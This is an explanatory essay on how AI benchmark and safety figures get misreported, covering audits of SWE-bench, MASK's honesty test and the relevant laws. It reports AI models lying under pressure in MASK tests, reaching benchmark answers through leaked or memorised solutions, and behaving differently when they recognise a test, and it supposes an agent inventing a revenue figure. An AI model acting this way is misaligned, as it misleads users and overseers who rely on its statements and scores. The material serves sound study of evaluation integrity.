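In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs bugs from open-source projects, and hidden tests are run on each repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, which caused many correct repairs to fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

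The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote because it is a share of the 138 problems audited, not of the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the benchmark, and did not establish how many of the 362 unaudited problems are faulty.

Overly strict tests make scores too low, but OpenAI also found contamination, which makes them too high. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

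OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, says that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

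These faults also push scores in both directions, because some tests reject correct repairs and others are too weak to catch incomplete ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

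A benchmark error that affects every model may distort their scores without changing their order. Epoch AI released a corrected FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across the full benchmark. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar. Developers who quoted the old scores had therefore tended to understate their models' ability, through no fault of their own.

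Errors in an answer key can also help an investigator. A model that works through a problem correctly will rarely arrive at the key's wrong answer, so a model that often gives the key's wrong answers has probably had access to the key.

The fault in a safety test may lie in what it counts as good behaviour. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) points out that a model described as safer than its predecessor is one that scored better on tests somebody built. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that the company objects to relying on refusal rates, because a model that refuses every question about suicide can score well while failing to direct anyone to help. Anthropic also warns that results can change with the order of the answer options, and that single-question tests miss harm that develops over a conversation.

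Suppose a test has 50 dangerous requests and 50 harmless ones that resemble them. A model that refuses all 100 scores 100% if the test counts only the dangerous requests, and 50% if it also counts wrongly refused harmless ones. A developer might publish the 100% score, sincerely believing that it measured safety. Anthropic would find it harder to claim that belief now that it has itself published the objection to counting only the dangerous requests.

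### Do the errors favour the reporter?

A developer's record of errors may be more informative than any single error. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to help or hurt the developer, ten of them would behave like ten tosses of a fair coin. At least nine would favour the developer in 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences (ten with exactly nine favourable errors and one with all ten), or about 1% of the time.

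Ten wrong scores from the same faulty script count as one error. The investigator also has to consider how the errors were found, because rivals and journalists look into impressive claims and have little reason to check modest ones. Suppose a developer makes 20 errors, ten flattering and ten unflattering, and outsiders discover nine of the flattering ones and one of the unflattering ones. The public record will then show nine flattering errors out of ten, although the developer's mistakes had no bias. Checking a random sample of the developer's figures would avoid this problem.

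A developer that checks disappointing scores more closely than good ones can produce the same record without lying, and random sampling won't correct for that. Suppose its staff catch nine of the ten errors that lower scores and one of the ten that raise them. The published figures will then contain nine flattering errors and one unflattering one.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was one-sided in a similar way. It covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but was poorly suited to finding tests that were too lax. This choice was sensible, because OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It also published the evidence of contamination in its own model, which doesn't suggest an attempt to flatter. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, the engineers identified lax tests as the most common problem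 in 9.4% of the benchmark.

Errors that mostly favour the reporter may come from a habit of checking low scores more than high ones, rather than from deception. Records of rechecks can help tell the two apart. One-sided checking could explain the pattern if staff reran 40 low scores and only two high ones, but not if they found errors that raised scores and left them in place.

### Did the reporter know?

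Take the laboratory that reported 78% when its model's true rate was 70%, and suppose the cause was a scoring script that counted some failed tasks as solved. The laboratory's degree of fault depends on what happened before publication:

- Its staff made the usual checks, and the bug was too subtle for them to catch. This is an honest error.
- They skipped a check that any competent team would have made. This is negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.
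- An engineer warned that the script was probably wrong, and an executive published the figure without asking anyone to look. This is recklessness, meaning disregard of a serious risk that the statement is false.
- The executive had seen the corrected figure of 70% and published 78% anyway. This is knowing misreporting.

The launch post looks the same in all four cases. Telling them apart requires drafts, test logs, messages and their dates, which outsiders rarely see.

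Outside reviewers have sometimes worked from little more than a company's own account. METR based its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a finished report can judge whether its argument holds together, but they have no independent way to discover a test that the company left out.

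Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. This access could let an evaluator compare a published figure with the runs behind it, if the records exist and the evaluator can find them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, offer a way to simulate how well different audit rules work against companies that shape their reports to escape scrutiny.

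#### What the reporter does on learning of an error

A reporter's response to learning of an error is evidence, even when its earlier state of mind is beyond reach.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the company had trained the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. A dated correction now states that the training data also included the benchmark's public test set. The false statement had understated how much of the benchmark the model had trained on. Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

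In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved check had found 11 answers that the model reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight. The change is tiny, but it went against the company's interest, and readers can see what happened. By contrast, readers learned of the changes to OpenAI's launch-day table for GPT-6 Astra because a journalist compared archived copies.

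How quickly and openly an organization discloses an error also matters. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* records that Epoch posted a notice a month before it finished correcting the benchmark, warning users that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. OpenAI publicly retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro instead of quietly ceasing to report the scores.

A company that expects exposure may prefer to confess first, so a correction doesn't prove that the original error was innocent. A correction is better evidence of good faith when it hurts the company and nobody was about to force it. A failure to respond is harder to interpret. The forum post on SWE-bench Pro says its author raised the faults with the maintainers and got no reply, but the maintainers may not have read the message.

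### What an AI system believed

An AI system has no private emails to compare with its public statements, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. The paper calls the second answer the model's belief.

Let *b* be the value the model believes. The reporting gap then splits into two parts:

*r* − *m* = (*r* − *b*) + (*b* − *m*).

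If a model solves 70% of a set of tasks (*m*), believes it solves 73% (*b*) and reports 78% (*r*), its report is 8 points too high. Three of those points come from a mistaken belief and five from reporting a higher score than it believes. An accuracy test compares *b* with *m*. MASK's honesty test compares *r* with *b*, but records only whether they differ, not by how much.

Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can verify, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test proceeds in three steps:

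1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting publicity for someone who needs a different number.
2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions check whether its answers fit together.
3. Another model extracts the value from each answer, and a program compares them. If the statement contradicts a consistent belief, it counts as a lie. If the model evades the question or has no consistent belief, it does not.

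*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one of the six types of pressure prompt as a test of whether a model invents or manipulates numerical data. This type is especially relevant to key metrics.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all now old. Among the ten whose rates they list, the share of examples containing a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A developer that presents a high factual score as evidence of honesty is therefore using a misleading definition. Ren and colleagues say developers often do this.

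MASK's honesty score can also mislead because it treats evasion the same as telling the truth. The score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model that evades 60% of the questions, lies on 20% and tells the truth on 20% scores 80%. A model that lies on 30% and tells the truth on 70% scores only 70%. Ren and colleagues publish the share of evasions separately, and anyone who quotes the score should include that share.

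#### Objections to MASK

The most serious objection is that the models may be playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK prompt in which a secret service agent has to tell the president whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that everything was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as a lie even if the model was only voicing a character and deceiving nobody.

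Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. Most found them much less plausible than a set of real prompts. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted suspicion in a model that would not otherwise have considered the matter.

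A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. If its belief had changed, its claim to be Qwen was an honest error. MASK is designed to avoid this problem by leaving out prompts that present new evidence for a falsehood. Gemini almost always dropped its MASK persona when told to stop role-playing, which suggests that its beliefs had not changed, but a model that was only playing a role, and not trying to deceive, would be expected to do the same.

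The same ambiguity affects one of MASK's checks. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, outside the pressure of the scenario, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers agreed with MASK's verdicts 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the model had the correct information, but a model that was only playing a role would also admit afterwards that its statement was false. MASK relies on scenarios in which the output could plausibly mislead someone, and doesn't check for intent to mislead.

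Artificial tests can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about the test they are taking respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Yet models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The study didn't use MASK, so this support is indirect.

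A model with a high MASK score may still be good at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the benchmark on 12 models and compared the results with how often each won a game as the secret impostor. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but won about as often as the average model. The comparison is exploratory, and a model may bluff well in a game that calls for bluffing without lying elsewhere.

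MASK also excludes omission. A model that reports its best run and never mentions the other 19 has made no false statement, so comparing *r* and *b* would not reveal the omission. An investigator could ask the model, in a neutral setting, how often the method usually works. The same approach is useful with companies. If a company claims 78% in a launch post but uses 70% in an internal plan written the same week, the plan is better evidence of what it believed.

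### What the law requires

Each law specifies the state of mind that matters, so courts and regulators rarely need a general theory of deception. Four legal standards could apply to a misreported key metric, depending on who it was reported to.

| Law | Conduct covered | State of mind | Nearest definition of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | None required | Effect-based, though a single claim can be enough |
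| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about following their own safety frameworks | No liability if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances | No exact match, but it excuses honest error |
| US securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Materially false or misleading statements connected with buying or selling securities | Intent, knowledge or recklessness | Carson's, which requires an intention to mislead but not a belief that the claim is false |
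| Article 101 of the EU AI Act | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, including supplying the European Commission with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Intention or negligence | Broader than any intention-based definition |

Suppose a developer publicly reports that its model gave useful help with 2% of requests about biological weapons, when the true rate was 10%. Its staff all believed the figure, but they had rechecked every alarming result and none of the reassuring ones. Under consumer-protection law, their sincerity is no defence if the claim would mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. California's suit against OpenAI relies on state unfair-competition law, which also doesn't require proof of intent.

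An investor would have a weaker case. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough for securities fraud under this rule. Lower courts accept recklessness, but they generally define it as an extreme departure from ordinary care, and one-sided checking might not qualify. The investor's case would be much stronger if an engineer had warned the executives about the one-sided checking. The SEC can also bring some claims over the sale of securities under another statute by proving only negligence.

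Under SB 53, it would matter whether the same staff acted in good faith and whether their checking was reasonable. They believed the figure, so they acted in good faith, and the outcome would depend on their checking. A developer that had never noticed the habit might persuade a court that its checking was reasonable, but one that had read its own researchers' complaints about the habit would struggle to do so. In Europe, a developer that had supplied the figure to the Commission could be fined for negligence alone, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

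SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, but the law separately penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a sincere and reasonable reading of the framework could therefore excuse OpenAI's claim to have complied. On the law's wording, that reading would not excuse the release if the framework did require the missing safeguards.

Laws that don't require proof of intent are easier to enforce, which makes a penalty more likely and misreporting less attractive. They also expose careful developers to liability for honest errors, and some may respond by publishing fewer figures. California's exception reduces that risk, but it gives developers an argument that outsiders can't check without internal records.

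None of these laws treats an AI system as the wrongdoer. If an agent invents a revenue figure and its user passes it on to investors, a court would look at what the user knew and whether they ignored obvious signs that the figure was false. The agent's reasoning might show that it invented the figure, but not that anyone at the company had read that reasoning.
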